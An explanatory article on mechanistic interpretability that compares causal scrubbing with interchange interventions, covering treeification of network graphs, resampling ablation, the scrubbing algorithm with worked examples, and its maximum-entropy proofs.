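# Treeification and input resampling in causal scrubbing, compared with interchange interventions

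## Neural networks as graphs, and hypotheses tested by swapping activations

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a trained neural network runs. A network computes its output through many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can read all of them, but they are unlabeled, so any account of what they represent is a conjecture until someone tests it. Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions both test such accounts by replacing the network's activations on one input with the corresponding activations from another, then checking whether the output behaves as the account implies. They differ most in how freely they mix inputs. Causal scrubbing gives every route through the network its own copy of the input, a step called treeification, while interchange interventions leave the network's connections unchanged.

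An introduction to interchange interventions from the Stanford AI Lab starts with a network that adds three numbers without error. Its answers alone cannot show how it adds. It might sum the first two numbers and then add the third, or sum the last two and then add the first. Swapping an activation can distinguish these two methods. A researcher runs the network on [1, 3, 5], the base input, but overwrites the hidden state that might hold the partial sum with the value it has on [4, 5, 6], the source input. If that state holds the sum of the first two numbers, it now contains 9 instead of 4, and the network should output 9 + 5 = 14. If it holds the sum of the last two, it now contains 11 instead of 8, and the network should output 1 + 11 = 12.

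### The network as a graph

To specify exactly what a swap replaces, researchers write the network as a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows in which no chain of arrows leads back to its start. Each point, or node, is a computation. An arrow, or edge, from one node to another means that the second node uses the first node's result. A path is a chain of edges from the input to the output. This graph of the actual network is the low-level graph, L. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) represents GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, as a graph that runs from the input tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model's internal components to the logits, the scores the model gives each possible next token.

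Nothing about a network settles how fine the graph should be. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use a network with two layers and skip connections, which add a layer's input back onto its output:

G(x) = f₁(A(x)) + A(x), where A(x) = f₀(x) + x.

One could draw all of this as a single node, draw A, f₁ and the final sum as separate nodes, give f₀ a node of its own, or split each layer function into two functions that add up to the original. These graphs all give the same output on every input, but they differ in which hypotheses one can state. If f₀ is inside A, the graph doesn't show a separate path from f₀ to f₁, so one can't state the hypothesis that this path has no effect.

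Coarse graphs can also be useful. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* includes a case study that reduces a small network for checking whether brackets balance to five computations. Three were attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text), and a single node combined everything else that feeds the final layer. The node for a head in the last layer also contained all the earlier computation on which that head relies. The choice of graph is therefore part of the claim being tested, and a test result applies to the network as divided by that graph.

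A graph with four nodes is enough to show how swaps work. The input A feeds B and C, B feeds C and D, and C feeds the output D. The three paths from A to D are A-B-D, A-B-C-D and A-C-D. B is the important node because its result goes to both C and D, and the two routes meet again at D.

### What a hypothesis is, and what it implies about swaps

A hypothesis consists of a second, simpler graph, H, and a matching that pairs each node of H with the node of L that is supposed to play the same role. Redwood Research, which calls these graphs I and G respectively, requires that different nodes of H go to different nodes of L, that every edge in H also exist in L, and that input match input and output match output. Nodes of L that are paired with a node of H are called important. The rest are called unimportant, which means that the behaviour under study should not depend on the information in them.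 In the causal abstraction literature, a group of nodes in L can also correspond to a single node of H. The matching pairs nodes but does not specify which activation represents which value. The hypothesis is also relative to a dataset. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues include the dataset in the definition of the behaviour, because an account that fits a network on one set of inputs may fail on another.

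Suppose the input to the four-node graph is a pair of nonzero integers (p, q). In L, node B passes on p, node C multiplies B by q, and node D checks whether B and C are both positive. The hypothesis is that only signs matter. In H, B outputs yes if p is positive and no otherwise, C checks whether B's output is the same as it would be for q, and D outputs yes if B and C are both yes. In the table, the base input is (−2, 3), the source input is (4, −5), and only B is replaced. Values from H are in brackets.

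| Node | Base input (−2, 3) | Source input (4, −5) | Base input, with B from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | −2 (no) | 4 (yes) | 4 (yes) |
| C | −6 (no) | −20 (no) | 12 (yes) |
| D | no (no) | no (no) | yes (yes) |

The network outputs "no" on each of the two inputs and "yes" on the mixture. The same swap in H also changes its output to "yes", so the hypothesis matches the network on this pair of inputs. The runs without a swap could not have shown this agreement, because D gives "no" in both.

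H also implies that some swaps should not change the output. With (−7, −1) as the source input, B goes from −2 to −7. H gives the answer no at B for both inputs, so under H the two activations are interchangeable. The swap moves C from −6 to −21, and the output stays at no, as H implies. Under a bad hypothesis, B matters only for whether p is even. Both −2 and 4 are even, so replacing one with the other should not change the output, but the table shows that it does.

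Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should be harmless if H is true, and checks that the network still performs as well. An interchange intervention may also swap in an activation that is different according to H. The experimenter then makes the corresponding change in H and checks that the two graphs still agree.

Neither test needs the missing dictionary. Two activations of B count as equivalent when H gives the same answer on the inputs that produced them, which one can check by running H. Redwood Research concedes that this is weaker than showing an activation represents a particular feature, and that some wrong hypotheses will pass.

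### Why the replacement comes from a real input

Ablation means replacing or removing part of a network to see what happens, and it was common well before either test existed. Researchers usually set a component's activations to zero or to their average over a dataset. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the Redwood work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues observe that such experiments are good at showing which components matter for a behaviour but poor at showing what information those components handle. The choice of replacement is important even when researchers only want to show that a component does not matter.

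When people say that an activation "does not matter", Redwood Research argues, they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task. Later parts of the network may well rely on the activation having a typical value, but not on which input it came from. The direct way to test this is resampling ablation, which replaces the activation with the one the same component has on a randomly drawn input. This keeps the usual spread of values and breaks only the link to the current input. A stronger claim would be that the network makes no use of the activation at all. A fair test of that would be to overwrite it with an enormous number or the error value NaN ("not a number"), but in practice this would wreck the network's behaviour, and hardly anyone intends so strong a claim.

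Zero and mean ablation can make information that the network does not use look important. Suppose B is +1 when p is even and −1 when p is odd, the two are equally common in the dataset, and the later nodes use only the square of B. Whether p is even then does not affect the output. But setting B to zero changes its square from 1 to 0, which may change the output. Mean ablation has the same effect because the average of B is also zero. Replacing B with its value on a random input keeps the square at 1 and leaves the output unchanged. Ablation can also cause the opposite error. A value that never occurs in normal operation can happen to push the network's answers towards the correct ones, which makes a component that the network needs look unnecessary.

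This argument seems right for the one kind of claim it addresses. Zero ablation is still useful for other purposes, such as finding out what happens when a component is deleted to save computing time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list resampling, a deliberate alteration of the base input, an averaged input and an all-zero input as options that correspond to different experiments. Unlike using a fixed value, resampling depends on the dataset. If every p in the data were even, B would never change, so resampling could not show whether B's sign mattered.

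### Causal abstraction, and where the two tests came from

Interchange interventions grew out of the theory of causal abstraction, which asks when a coarse causal description of a system is faithful to a detailed one. The idea is older than its use on neural networks. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, trace it back at least to work by Herbert Simon and Albert Ando in 1961, and mention later applications to weather patterns, human brains and epidemics. The central condition is that two routes lead to the same place. One can intervene on the detailed system, let the consequences play out, and translate the result into the coarse description. Or one can translate the intervention first and carry it out on the coarse description. If H is a causal abstraction of L, the results agree. In symbols:

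τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on L, and L_i is L with that intervention applied. Solve gives the resulting values of all the nodes, τ translates values in L into values in H, and ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. In the sign example, fixing B at 4 on the base input (−2, 3) gives 4, 12 and yes at B, C and D, which all translate to yes. Translating the intervention first means setting B to yes in H and running H on the same input, which also gives yes at all three nodes.

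The condition covers the intermediate nodes as well as the output, so it does need a dictionary. Geiger and colleagues build one from ordinary runs: if B has the value 4 on an input where H has the value yes at B, then 4 translates to yes. A consistent translation may not exist. If the hypothesis were instead that B represents the sign of q, the inputs (4, 3) and (4, −5) would give the same activation at B but opposite values in H, so H could not be an abstraction of L under that matching.

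The first experiments on a language model were in Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They studied BERT, a language model, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed in a single word. For example, "The children are not holding plants" entails "the children are not holding flowers", and without the "not" the entailment runs the other way. A two-step algorithm solves the task by storing the relation between the two words in a variable, lexrel, and then reversing it if the sentence contains "not". The researchers first trained probes, small classifiers that try to extract a piece of information from a network's activations. The results fitted the algorithm, but a probe can find information that the network never uses. Interventions test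 directly whether the network uses it, and on large subsets of the examples, though not all of them, BERT's causal behaviour mirrored the algorithm's. Further papers in 2021 and 2022 developed the theory, applied the method to computer vision and harder language tasks, and introduced interchange intervention accuracy, a score for how often L and H agree after a swap.

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published causal scrubbing in December 2022 as a general form of the existing practice of ablating a component and measuring how much performance drops. They cite Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien's work on how GPT-2 identifies the indirect object of a sentence as a strong influence. They objected that researchers judged each interpretation by checks invented for the occasion, so they derived the swaps mechanically from the hypothesis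 and made as many of them at once as the hypothesis permits.

The two lines of work had developed mostly separately. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, June 2023) compared them with a third approach, Jenner's own, and found that each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had also co-authored causal scrubbing. The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues then described both tests in one formalism, in which the replacement values in causal scrubbing come from nested interchange interventions. The paper still classifies causal scrubbing under ablation, because the procedure never intervenes on H and uses it only to decide which source inputs are admissible.

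## Unrolling the graph into a tree with one input copy per path

Overwriting a node changes what every later node receives from it, so it cannot isolate one of several paths from that node. In the two-layer network of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the node A(x) = f₀(x) + x feeds both f₁ and the final sum. Suppose a researcher thinks that both layers matter but that f₁ does not use f₀'s output. This can happen in a transformer when a later layer reads from a different part of the activation space from the one an earlier layer writes to. To test the claim, f₁ should receive f₀'s output on another input while the final sum still receives f₀'s output on the original input, but overwriting f₀ changes A for both.

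### Copying every shared part

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this with an operation called Treeify. When several consumers share the output of one part of the graph, Treeify gives each consumer its own copy of that part and everything upstream of it. It repeats this until every output has a single consumer.

Here A has two consumers, so it splits into two copies, each with its own f₀. Each copy of A uses x both directly and through f₀, so the tree has four copies of the input. The order of copying does not matter. Splitting x first gives one copy for f₀ and one for the skip connection, and splitting A then doubles both.

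In algebra, one writes the function out in full and gives each x its own label:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

When all four inputs are the same, G_T gives the same output as G. Each input copy belongs to exactly one path:

| Input copy | Path to the output |
|---|---|
| x₀ | skips both layers |
| x₁ | goes through f₀, skips f₁ |
| x₂ | skips f₀, goes through f₁ |
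| x₃ | goes through f₀, then f₁ |

The claim that f₁ ignores f₀ now means that x₃ does not affect the output. Suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares its input. On x = 1 the network outputs 3² + 3 = 12. Changing only x₃ to 2 gives (4 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 28, so the claim is false. Overwriting f₀ in the original graph with its value on 2 would give 5² + 5 = 30, because the swap also affects the path from x₁. That overwrite would change the output even if f₁ ignored f₀, making a true claim look false.

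Researchers can test any set of paths by giving the base input to the copies on the important paths and a different input to the others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the result is a deterministic version of the path-specific effect, which Judea Pearl defined for causal models in general.

The effect of a swap on one path can depend on the inputs to the other paths, because the tree does not split the output into a sum with one term per path. In the example, f₁ squares the sum of what arrives from x₂ and x₃, so changing x₃ from 1 to 2 raises the output by 16 when x₂ is 1 but lowers it by 4 when x₂ is −4. *On residual network depth* (Dherin and Munn, 2025) does expand residual networks into a sum, but its term for two successive layers multiplies the earlier layer's output by the slope of the later layer, which is not the same as running one layer after the other.

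### Three inputs reaching one node

The four-node graph needs two copies of B, because B feeds both C and D. Call the copy that feeds D directly B₁, and the copy that feeds C B₂. The input then has three consumers, B₁, B₂ and C, so it needs three copies:

```
D
├── B₁ ── A₁
└── C
    ├── B₂ ── A₂
    └── A₃
```

The original paths A-B-D, A-B-C-D and A-C-D now start from A₁, A₂ and A₃ respectively. In the sign-checking network, where B is p, C is B times q and D checks that B and C are both positive, set A₁ to (4, −5), A₂ to (−2, 3) and A₃ to (−7, −1). Then B₁ is 4, B₂ is −2, C is −2 × −1 = 2, and D outputs yes. This output depends on p from two different inputs and q from a third.

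Swaps in the original graph can't produce this mixture if each replacement comes from an ordinary run on one input. Jenner and colleagues explain that D reads only B and C, so at most two inputs can reach it. If a researcher replaces only B or only C, D depends on the base input and one source input. If the researcher replaces both from different sources, D depends on those two sources and no longer on the base input. The third input is useful because some false hypotheses may fail only when all three paths carry different inputs.

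A tree also removes the need to overwrite activations. Each node has input copies that no other branch uses, so setting all the copies upstream of a node to one new input gives the node its value on that input without changing the other branches. For example, setting A₂ and A₃ to (4, −5) makes C equal to −20, as writing −20 into C would. Any combination of swaps is then a list of inputs, one for each copy. Chan and colleagues use this to give a second definition of causal scrubbing. They treeify both L and H, and the test becomes a rule for drawing such lists at random while preserving what H requires.

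### Other rewrites that leave the function unchanged

Treeification redraws the network without changing what it computes on any single input. Redwood Research allows any rewrite with this property. For instance, a researcher can split an activation into the part in a chosen subspace and the remainder, then claim that only the first part contains a certain feature. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also split an activation into its average and its deviation from that average. The average is then unimportant by definition, since resampling it returns the same value.

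Another rewrite tests a formula for what a component computes. If the formula predicts φ(x) for an activation B(x), one can write

B(x) = φ(x) + (B(x) − φ(x))

and claim that only φ(x) matters. The test then takes the second term, the residual, from another input. Suppose the formula for B in the sign-checking network is φ = p, but B really computes p + 0.1q. On (−2, 3), B is −2 + 0.3 = −1.7. Taking the residual from (4, −5) makes it −2 − 0.5 = −2.5, and D still answers no. If B really computes p + q, the residual contains information that the network needs. B is then 1 on (−2, 3) and D answers yes, but with the residual from (4, −5) B becomes −7 and D answers no.

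This rewrite is most useful for continuous quantities, because causal scrubbing allows a swap only between inputs with exactly the same value, and two inputs seldom match exactly. In the bracket checker, Redwood Research used it for a first-layer attention head that seemed to compute the share of brackets that were open.

Rewrites also affect which claims a hypothesis can include. Jenner and colleagues describe treeification as the only way causal scrubbing is stricter than the other methods they compare. A commenter who had used causal scrubbing preferred to call it more expressive, because it allows claims such as "this head in the first layer matters only to that head in the second". Both descriptions seem right to me in different settings.

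The tree tests a fixed hypothesis on additional mixtures of inputs that the network might fail on. It also lets a researcher who is still choosing a hypothesis make claims about single paths, which they could not express with the original graph.

In their reply to the commenter, the authors worried that if researchers may use any rewrite that preserves the function, a hypothesis about the new graph no longer makes a precise claim about the original computation. Redwood Research gives extreme examples of rewrites that don't explain how the network works. One could replace the whole network with a lookup table of its outputs. If the behaviour under study is the network's error score and the network never errs, one could replace everything with the constant zero.

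Treeification is much milder, since it keeps every function, and every path in the tree is also a path in the network. But it hides that several copies are one computation. The commenter suggested this could matter for a network that models several sensors watching the same diamond. A method for detecting sensor tampering might rely on all the sensor readings having one common cause inside the network, and separate copies would remove that constraint.

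Chan and colleagues call the freedom to rewrite the network's graph one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach. Redwood Research hoped to expose false hypotheses by letting an adversary add details to them and checking whether the score changed. When both sides use the same graph, one can combine their hypotheses by allowing only the swaps that both allow. But an adversary may rewrite the network into a graph of a different shape, and the two hypotheses may then be impossible to combine. The Alignment Research Center, which had worked on much the same problem, had not solved it when Redwood Research published in 2022.

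### How many paths there are, and what they cost

A residual block is a layer with a skip connection, so the output of block i is yᵢ = fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁) + yᵢ₋₁. Because yᵢ₋₁ appears twice, each block doubles the number of paths, and a stack of n blocks has 2ⁿ paths. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Veit, Wilber and Belongie unrolled image-recognition networks this way six years before causal scrubbing. They labelled each path with a string of n digits, using 1 for each block the path enters and 0 for each block it skips.

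Two blocks give 4 paths. The smallest GPT-2 model has 24 blocks, two in each of its 12 layers, which give 16,777,216 paths. If the 12 attention heads in each layer are separate nodes, each layer has 13 ways past its attention block and 2 past its other block, so the count rises to 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion. The number of edges grows far more slowly, and *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes the growth as quadratic. If the input, the 24 blocks and the output are the nodes, and each reads from all the earlier ones, there are 26 × 25 / 2 = 325 edges.

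The code for causal scrubbing uses a recursive function that starts at the output and works backwards, without building the tree. For each parent node that H includes, the function draws an input that H treats as equivalent at that node, then calls itself on that node. For each parent that H leaves out, it reads the activation from an ordinary run on a random input and goes no further back, so it need not visit every path in L.

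If H includes the whole four-node graph, the call for D leads to calls for B and C, and the call for C leads to another call for B. The code therefore computes B twice, as B₁ and B₂, on inputs it draws separately. Including the calls for the input, there are seven calls, one for each node of the tree.

The number of calls depends on the tree of H. A larger L makes each ordinary run take more compute but does not add calls. If every node of H has only one consumer, H is already a tree and the number of calls equals its number of nodes. In the worst case, H is built like a stack of residual blocks and each further stage doubles the calls, so Jenner and colleagues give the worst-case time as exponential in the size of H. In practice, the number of calls can stay small. Redwood Research's most detailed hypothesis about the bracket checker mixed up to 51 inputs in one run, 42 of which fed a single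 head, one for each position in the sequence.

This saving depends on stopping at the nodes that H leaves out. The version of the algorithm in Geiger et al. (2025) also recurses through those nodes, so the computation it needs would grow with the number of paths in L.

Reusing inputs saves work too. Path patching, the test for which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use Treeify, needs only a base input x_r and one other input x_c. If only the path of x₂ matters, the network computes

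f₁(f₀(x_c) + x_r) + f₀(x_c) + x_c

and the software can calculate f₀(x_c) once and use it twice. Causal scrubbing generally draws more distinct inputs, which leaves fewer repeated values to reuse.

An ordinary interchange intervention takes linear time because it keeps the original graph. It runs both L and H once on each source input and once on the base input, and each run computes every node at most once. The number of possible interventions is still exponential, since k intermediate nodes give 2ᵏ sets of nodes to replace, before counting the choices of inputs. Jenner and colleagues think a fairly small sample of interventions would plausibly be enough, but they are not sure how much it would miss.

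Jenner and colleagues suggest that causal scrubbing could take a similar shortcut by following only a small random part of H's tree. For example, the code could stop early at some important nodes and read their activations from an ordinary run on the input it has just drawn. Everything upstream of those nodes would then share one input, so the test would try fewer mixtures of inputs. They do not know whether the test would still be as strict.

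How one samples the tree could also matter. In a network with 54 residual blocks, Veit and colleagues found that more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, but most of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the network during training, came from paths through only about 5 to 17 blocks. Gradient during training is not the same as influence on the output, but if influence is nearly as uneven, a sample that treats all paths alike would mostly miss the short paths with the most influence.

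## How causal scrubbing chooses inputs for the parts that matter

When causal scrubbing fills the tree's input copies, it may make any swap that the hypothesis doesn't rule out, so Redwood Research describes a hypothesis as an "intervention blacklist". At an important node, the algorithm picks at random among the inputs that are equivalent there under the hypothesis.

### The algorithm

The function below is a simplified version of Redwood's run_scrub. It takes a node and an input x, and returns a replacement for the node's activation on x. The parents of a node are the nodes whose results it uses directly.

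```
scrub(node, x):
    if node is the input node:
        return x
    for each parent P of node in H:
        new_x = random input from the dataset on which
                H has the same value at P as it has on x
        activation[P] = scrub(P, new_x)
    return L's computation at node, applied to these activations
```

To run the test once, a researcher draws a base input from the dataset and calls the function on the output node. The sketch omits the random draws for parents not in H.

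Each call passes its newly drawn input to the next call, so a draw has to match the most recent input on its own branch, which may differ from the base input.

### One run, draw by draw

In Redwood's example, each input is three numbers and a label, such as (5, 6, 7, True) or (8, 0, 4, True). In H, node A checks whether the first number is above 3, node B checks whether the second is, and node D computes the OR of A and B. A final node compares D's output with the label. The third number is unimportant, and so is node C, which feeds D in L.

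Redwood doesn't specify L or the dataset, so suppose the dataset has five equally likely inputs:

- (5, 6, 7, True)
- (8, 0, 4, True)
- (1, 9, 2, True)
- (0, 1, 8, False)
- (3, 2, 5, False)

In L, A subtracts 3 from the first number and outputs zero if the result is negative. B does the same with the second number. D does not use C and outputs yes if A + B is positive. The numbers and the label also each have their own node, which reads the value from the input.

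Let the base input be (5, 6, 7, True). One possible run makes these draws, in this order:

| Node | What the new input must match | Inputs that qualify | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | OR is yes, as on (5, 6, 7, True) | 3 | (8, 0, 4, True) |
| A | first number above 3, as in (8, 0, 4, True) | 2 | (5, 6, 7, True) |
| First number | first number is 5 | 1 | (5, 6, 7, True) |
| B | second number not above 3, as in (8, 0, 4, True) | 3 | (0, 1, 8, False) |
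| Second number | second number is 1 | 1 | (0, 1, 8, False) |
| Label | label is True, as on (5, 6, 7, True) | 3 | (1, 9, 2, True) |

The function makes one more draw below each number and the label, for the input node. The value of H at that node is the whole input, so in a dataset without duplicates the only match is the input the function already has. The function also makes one unrestricted draw for each of D, A and B, to cover the parts that H leaves out, which have no effect in this L.

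Causal scrubbing then computes the activations from the bottom up. A receives 5 and outputs 2, B receives 1 and outputs 0, and D outputs yes because 2 is positive. That agrees with the label, True. In an ordinary run on the base input, A outputs 2, B outputs 3, and D also outputs yes.

B's answer under H changes during the run, because the second number is above 3 in the base input but not in the input B ends up using. The swap is still allowed because A and B only had to match D's own draw, (8, 0, 4, True), where the first number alone makes the OR yes. H's value at D stays the same because A and B keep their values from that draw, which has the same OR as the base input.

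The earlier draft by Chan and colleagues describes this rule correctly in the text, but its code draws a separate input for each parent and requires the match at the node itself. For D, the draft's code could draw (1, 9, 2, True) for A and (8, 0, 4, True) for B, since the OR is yes on both. A and B would both output 0 and D would output no, so the test would penalise a network that works exactly as H describes. This would happen one time in nine on a base input labelled True. The published code requires the match at the parent.

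*Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* restates the algorithm with the matching done at the node itself, but its version starts all the important parents from the same new input and then draws a separate input for each. This gives the right result because A and B again have to match a single input.

### What the draws test

A different network can label all five inputs correctly and still get the run above wrong. Suppose A and B pass on their numbers unchanged, and D outputs yes if the sum is above 6. The five sums are 11, 8, 10, 1 and 5, so every output is correct. But in the run above, D receives 5 and 1, which add up to 6, so it incorrectly outputs no.

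If D's draw is (8, 0, 4, True), A can receive 5 or 8 and B can receive 0, 1 or 2. Two of these six combinations fail, those in which A receives 5 and B receives 0 or 1. If D's draw is (1, 9, 2, True), one combination in six fails, the one in which A receives 0 and B receives 6. The other three draws never cause an error. Each of the five inputs is equally likely to be D's draw, so accuracy over many runs falls from 100% to 90%.

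Causal scrubbing therefore tests whether inputs that are equivalent at a node under H are interchangeable there in L. For this network they are not, because 5 and 8 are both above 3 but lead to different answers when the second number is 0. A less specific hypothesis that merged A and B into a single node for the OR would pass, because each run would compute D from one whole input and accuracy would stay at 100%. That result would also be right, since the network does compute the OR on this dataset, though not by checking each number separately.

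Causal scrubbing uses H's values only to group inputs. If D in H computed "neither number is above 3" instead of the OR, the same inputs would still share a value and all the draws would be the same. The test compares L's average score after scrubbing with its average score in ordinary runs, but never compares L's output with H's. An interchange intervention does, so it would detect the reversed answer. Causal scrubbing also passes some wrong accounts of how A and B combine, because H's values never change in a way that would reveal the error.

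An advantage of this arrangement is that H and L can have different types of output, such as a yes or no for H and an error score for L. H can also be an imperfect rule. Redwood points out that if H's answer disagrees with the label on some inputs, the hypothesis implies that the network should make mistakes on those inputs.

### The draws as a distribution over lists of inputs

In an appendix, Redwood Research derives the distribution of the input lists drawn for the tree. H and L must have the same shape for the proofs, so Redwood first adds nodes to H for the parts that H left out. The added nodes have a constant value, so any input can replace any other there.

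**Lemma 1.** At every node of H's tree, the values from its parents have the same joint distribution under scrubbing as in ordinary runs.

In the five-input dataset, A and B answer yes-yes on one input, yes-no on one, no-yes on one, and no-no on two. Scrubbing sends these pairs to D with the same frequencies. If the algorithm drew inputs for A and B independently, yes-yes would occur in 4 of 25 runs instead of 5 of 25.

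The proof first shows that the input drawn for each node follows the distribution of the dataset. The base input does so by definition. Now suppose the input at some node does too, and the algorithm draws a new input for one of that node's parents. It draws at random from the group of inputs that share H's value at the parent with the old input. The new input is therefore as likely to fall in each group as an input drawn from the dataset, and its distribution within the group also matches. For D in the example, the group of inputs on which the OR is yes comes up 3/5 of the time and each member then has a 1/3 chance, so each is drawn with probability 1/5, the same as in the dataset.

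The rest of the proof works up from the bottom of the tree. The input drawn for each parent gives that parent the same value in H as the node's own input does, so the node receives the same H values as in an ordinary run on its own input. Because that input follows the dataset's distribution, these values have their ordinary joint distribution too.

Lemma 1 applies only to H's values, so L's activations can still arrive in combinations that never occur in the dataset, as 5 and 1 did above. It also applies to each node separately, so two copies of the same node can have different values. In the sign-checking network, B is p and C is B times q. On the base input (−2, 3), B and C are both "no" under H. The algorithm can draw (−7, −1) for the copy of B that feeds D, and (4, −5) for C. The copy of B that feeds C must then match (4, −5), so it is "yes" while the other copy is "no". D still receives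 "no" from both B and C, as Lemma 1 requires, but no single value of p could give both copies of B their values.

**Theorem 2.** Of all the distributions over lists of inputs that satisfy Lemma 1, causal scrubbing produces the one with the highest entropy.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a random quantity is. If its possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and four equally likely outcomes have 2. Theorem 2 means that scrubbing makes the choice of inputs as unpredictable as possible while keeping the joint distribution of H's values at every node.

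The proof moves a cut through the tree. A cut is a minimal set of edges that separates the input copies from the output. It starts at the edges into the output node, where Lemma 1 already fixes the whole distribution, so there is nothing to maximise. The cut then moves past one node at a time. If y is the node's value, x stands for the values arriving at it, and z stands for the values on the rest of the cut, then

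Ent(x, z) = Ent(y, z) + Ent(x) − Ent(y) − I(x; z | y).

This holds because x determines y. The last term, the conditional mutual information, measures how much x and z depend on each other given y, and it is never negative.

The previous step already made Ent(y, z) as large as possible, and Lemma 1 fixes Ent(x) and Ent(y), so Ent(x, z) is largest when the last term is smallest. Scrubbing makes that term zero, because the draws below the node depend on the rest of the tree only through y. The entropy is therefore at its maximum after each step, all the way down to the input copies. With finitely many possible inputs, only one distribution reaches the maximum, because entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear.

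Only H's value at the node where a branch joins the tree connects that branch to the rest. If L relies on any other connection between them, such as the total of two numbers staying above 6, scrubbing breaks that connection.

### Counting the entropy

The same formula gives the total amount of mixing. The entropy of the scrubbed list equals the entropy of H's output plus the sum of the information lost at each node of the tree. The information lost at a node is the entropy of its inputs minus the entropy of its output.

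For example, suppose the input is a pair of bits, with 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally likely. In H, one node reads the first bit, another reads the second, and the output is the OR of the two bits. The tree has two copies of the input, one below each node that reads a bit.

| Part of the total | Bits |
|---|---|
| Output, which is 1 three times out of four | 0.811 |
| Lost at the OR (2 bits arrive, 0.811 leave) | 1.189 |
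| Lost when reading the first bit (2 arrive, 1 leaves) | 1 |
| Lost when reading the second bit (2 arrive, 1 leaves) | 1 |
| **Total** | **4** |

In ordinary runs, both copies hold the same pair of bits, so their joint entropy is 2 bits. Over many scrubbed runs, the two copies are independent and all 16 combinations are equally likely, so their joint entropy is 4 bits, the maximum for two pairs of bits.

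However, a given base input restricts which combinations are allowed. If the base input is 00, the OR must be 0, and only 4 of the 16 combinations qualify. One of them has 01 in the first copy and 10 in the second. Each pair has an OR of 1, but the tree reads only the 0 from each. The other three base inputs each allow the remaining 12 combinations.

A hypothesis in which the OR is computed directly from the pair has a single copy of the input and a total of 0.811 + 1.189 = 2 bits. Separating the two readings from the OR adds 2 bits, because each reading discards one bit, which the algorithm can resample. For the same reason, the network adding two numbers passed under the less specific hypothesis and failed under the more specific one.

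The result also depends on the dataset. If it contained only 00 and 11, the output would have 1 bit and no node would lose anything, so the total would be 1 bit, as in an ordinary run. Every draw would return the original input, and the hypothesis would pass without a real test. A hypothesis in which both nodes read the first bit would also pass, because the two bits are always the same. Redwood concedes that causal scrubbing can't distinguish between two features that are perfectly correlated in the data.

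### Why make all the swaps at once

If H is true, any set of allowed swaps should leave the score unchanged. Redwood could have tried these sets one by one or looked for the most damaging one. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of causal scrubbing, explained the choice in a comment on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, which tests the method on small graphs whose workings are known. He thinks of the algorithm as working out the "single most aggressive prediction" of a hypothesis, but was unsure whether it succeeds. He later suggested choosing the allowed swaps that make the hypothesis look worst instead.

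Maximum-entropy draws can lower accuracy much less than the worst possible draws. For the network that answers yes when the sum is above 6, random draws lower accuracy to 90%, while an opponent who picks the draws can lower it to 40%. On each of the three base inputs labelled True, the opponent can make the network fail by drawing (8, 0, 4, True) for D, then sending 5 to A and 0 to B. The network still gets the two inputs labelled False right, because two numbers that are each at most 3 can't add up to more than 6.

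Shlegeris equated the search for the worst swaps with letting an opponent add details to H and then scrubbing as usual. Another commenter pointed out that always using the same bad replacement can do more damage, and the example supports this. Extra detail in H only divides the inputs into smaller groups, and by the proof of Lemma 1 each of the five inputs still reaches A in a fifth of the runs. The network fails only when A receives 5 or 0, so adding detail cannot push accuracy below 60%.

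An author of the post liked a worst-case test because it would have caught their main examples of false hypotheses that pass, but expected it to give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. That seems a fair objection for a researcher who wants to see whether the latest change to a hypothesis improved it. The worst-case test looks like the better choice for ruling out a hidden flaw.

### When few inputs match exactly

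Resampling can change the input only if the dataset contains another input that gives H the same value at that node. Near the output of the five-input example, two or three inputs qualified for each draw, but further back, where H's value was a specific number, only one did. In a real dataset, the same thing happens whenever H has a very detailed value at a node. Redwood's example is a hypothesis about text in which one first name appears at positions 12, 45 and 317, and one last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. There is probably only one such text on the web, so the draw returns the original text.

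When no other input matches, nothing is really swapped and the model gets its normal score, which makes the hypothesis look better than it should. A high score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the draws returned a different input.

If researchers can generate inputs to order, one remedy is to construct matching inputs instead of searching a fixed dataset. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies a network that steers a mouse through computer-generated mazes towards a piece of cheese, and identifies 11 channels (groups of activations) that track where the cheese is. To test this, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with activations from another maze that had the cheese in the same place, and compared the effect with using activations from a random maze. Matching inputs are harder to construct for natural text, because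 a generated passage may have the right names in the right places but differ from real text in ways that affect the network.

Continuous features cause the same problem on almost every draw. In the bracket checker, a sequence with a 0.50 share of open brackets can't replace one with a 0.51 share, even though the swap should hardly matter. Redwood considers it inconsistent to require exact matches while accepting hypotheses that preserve performance only roughly.

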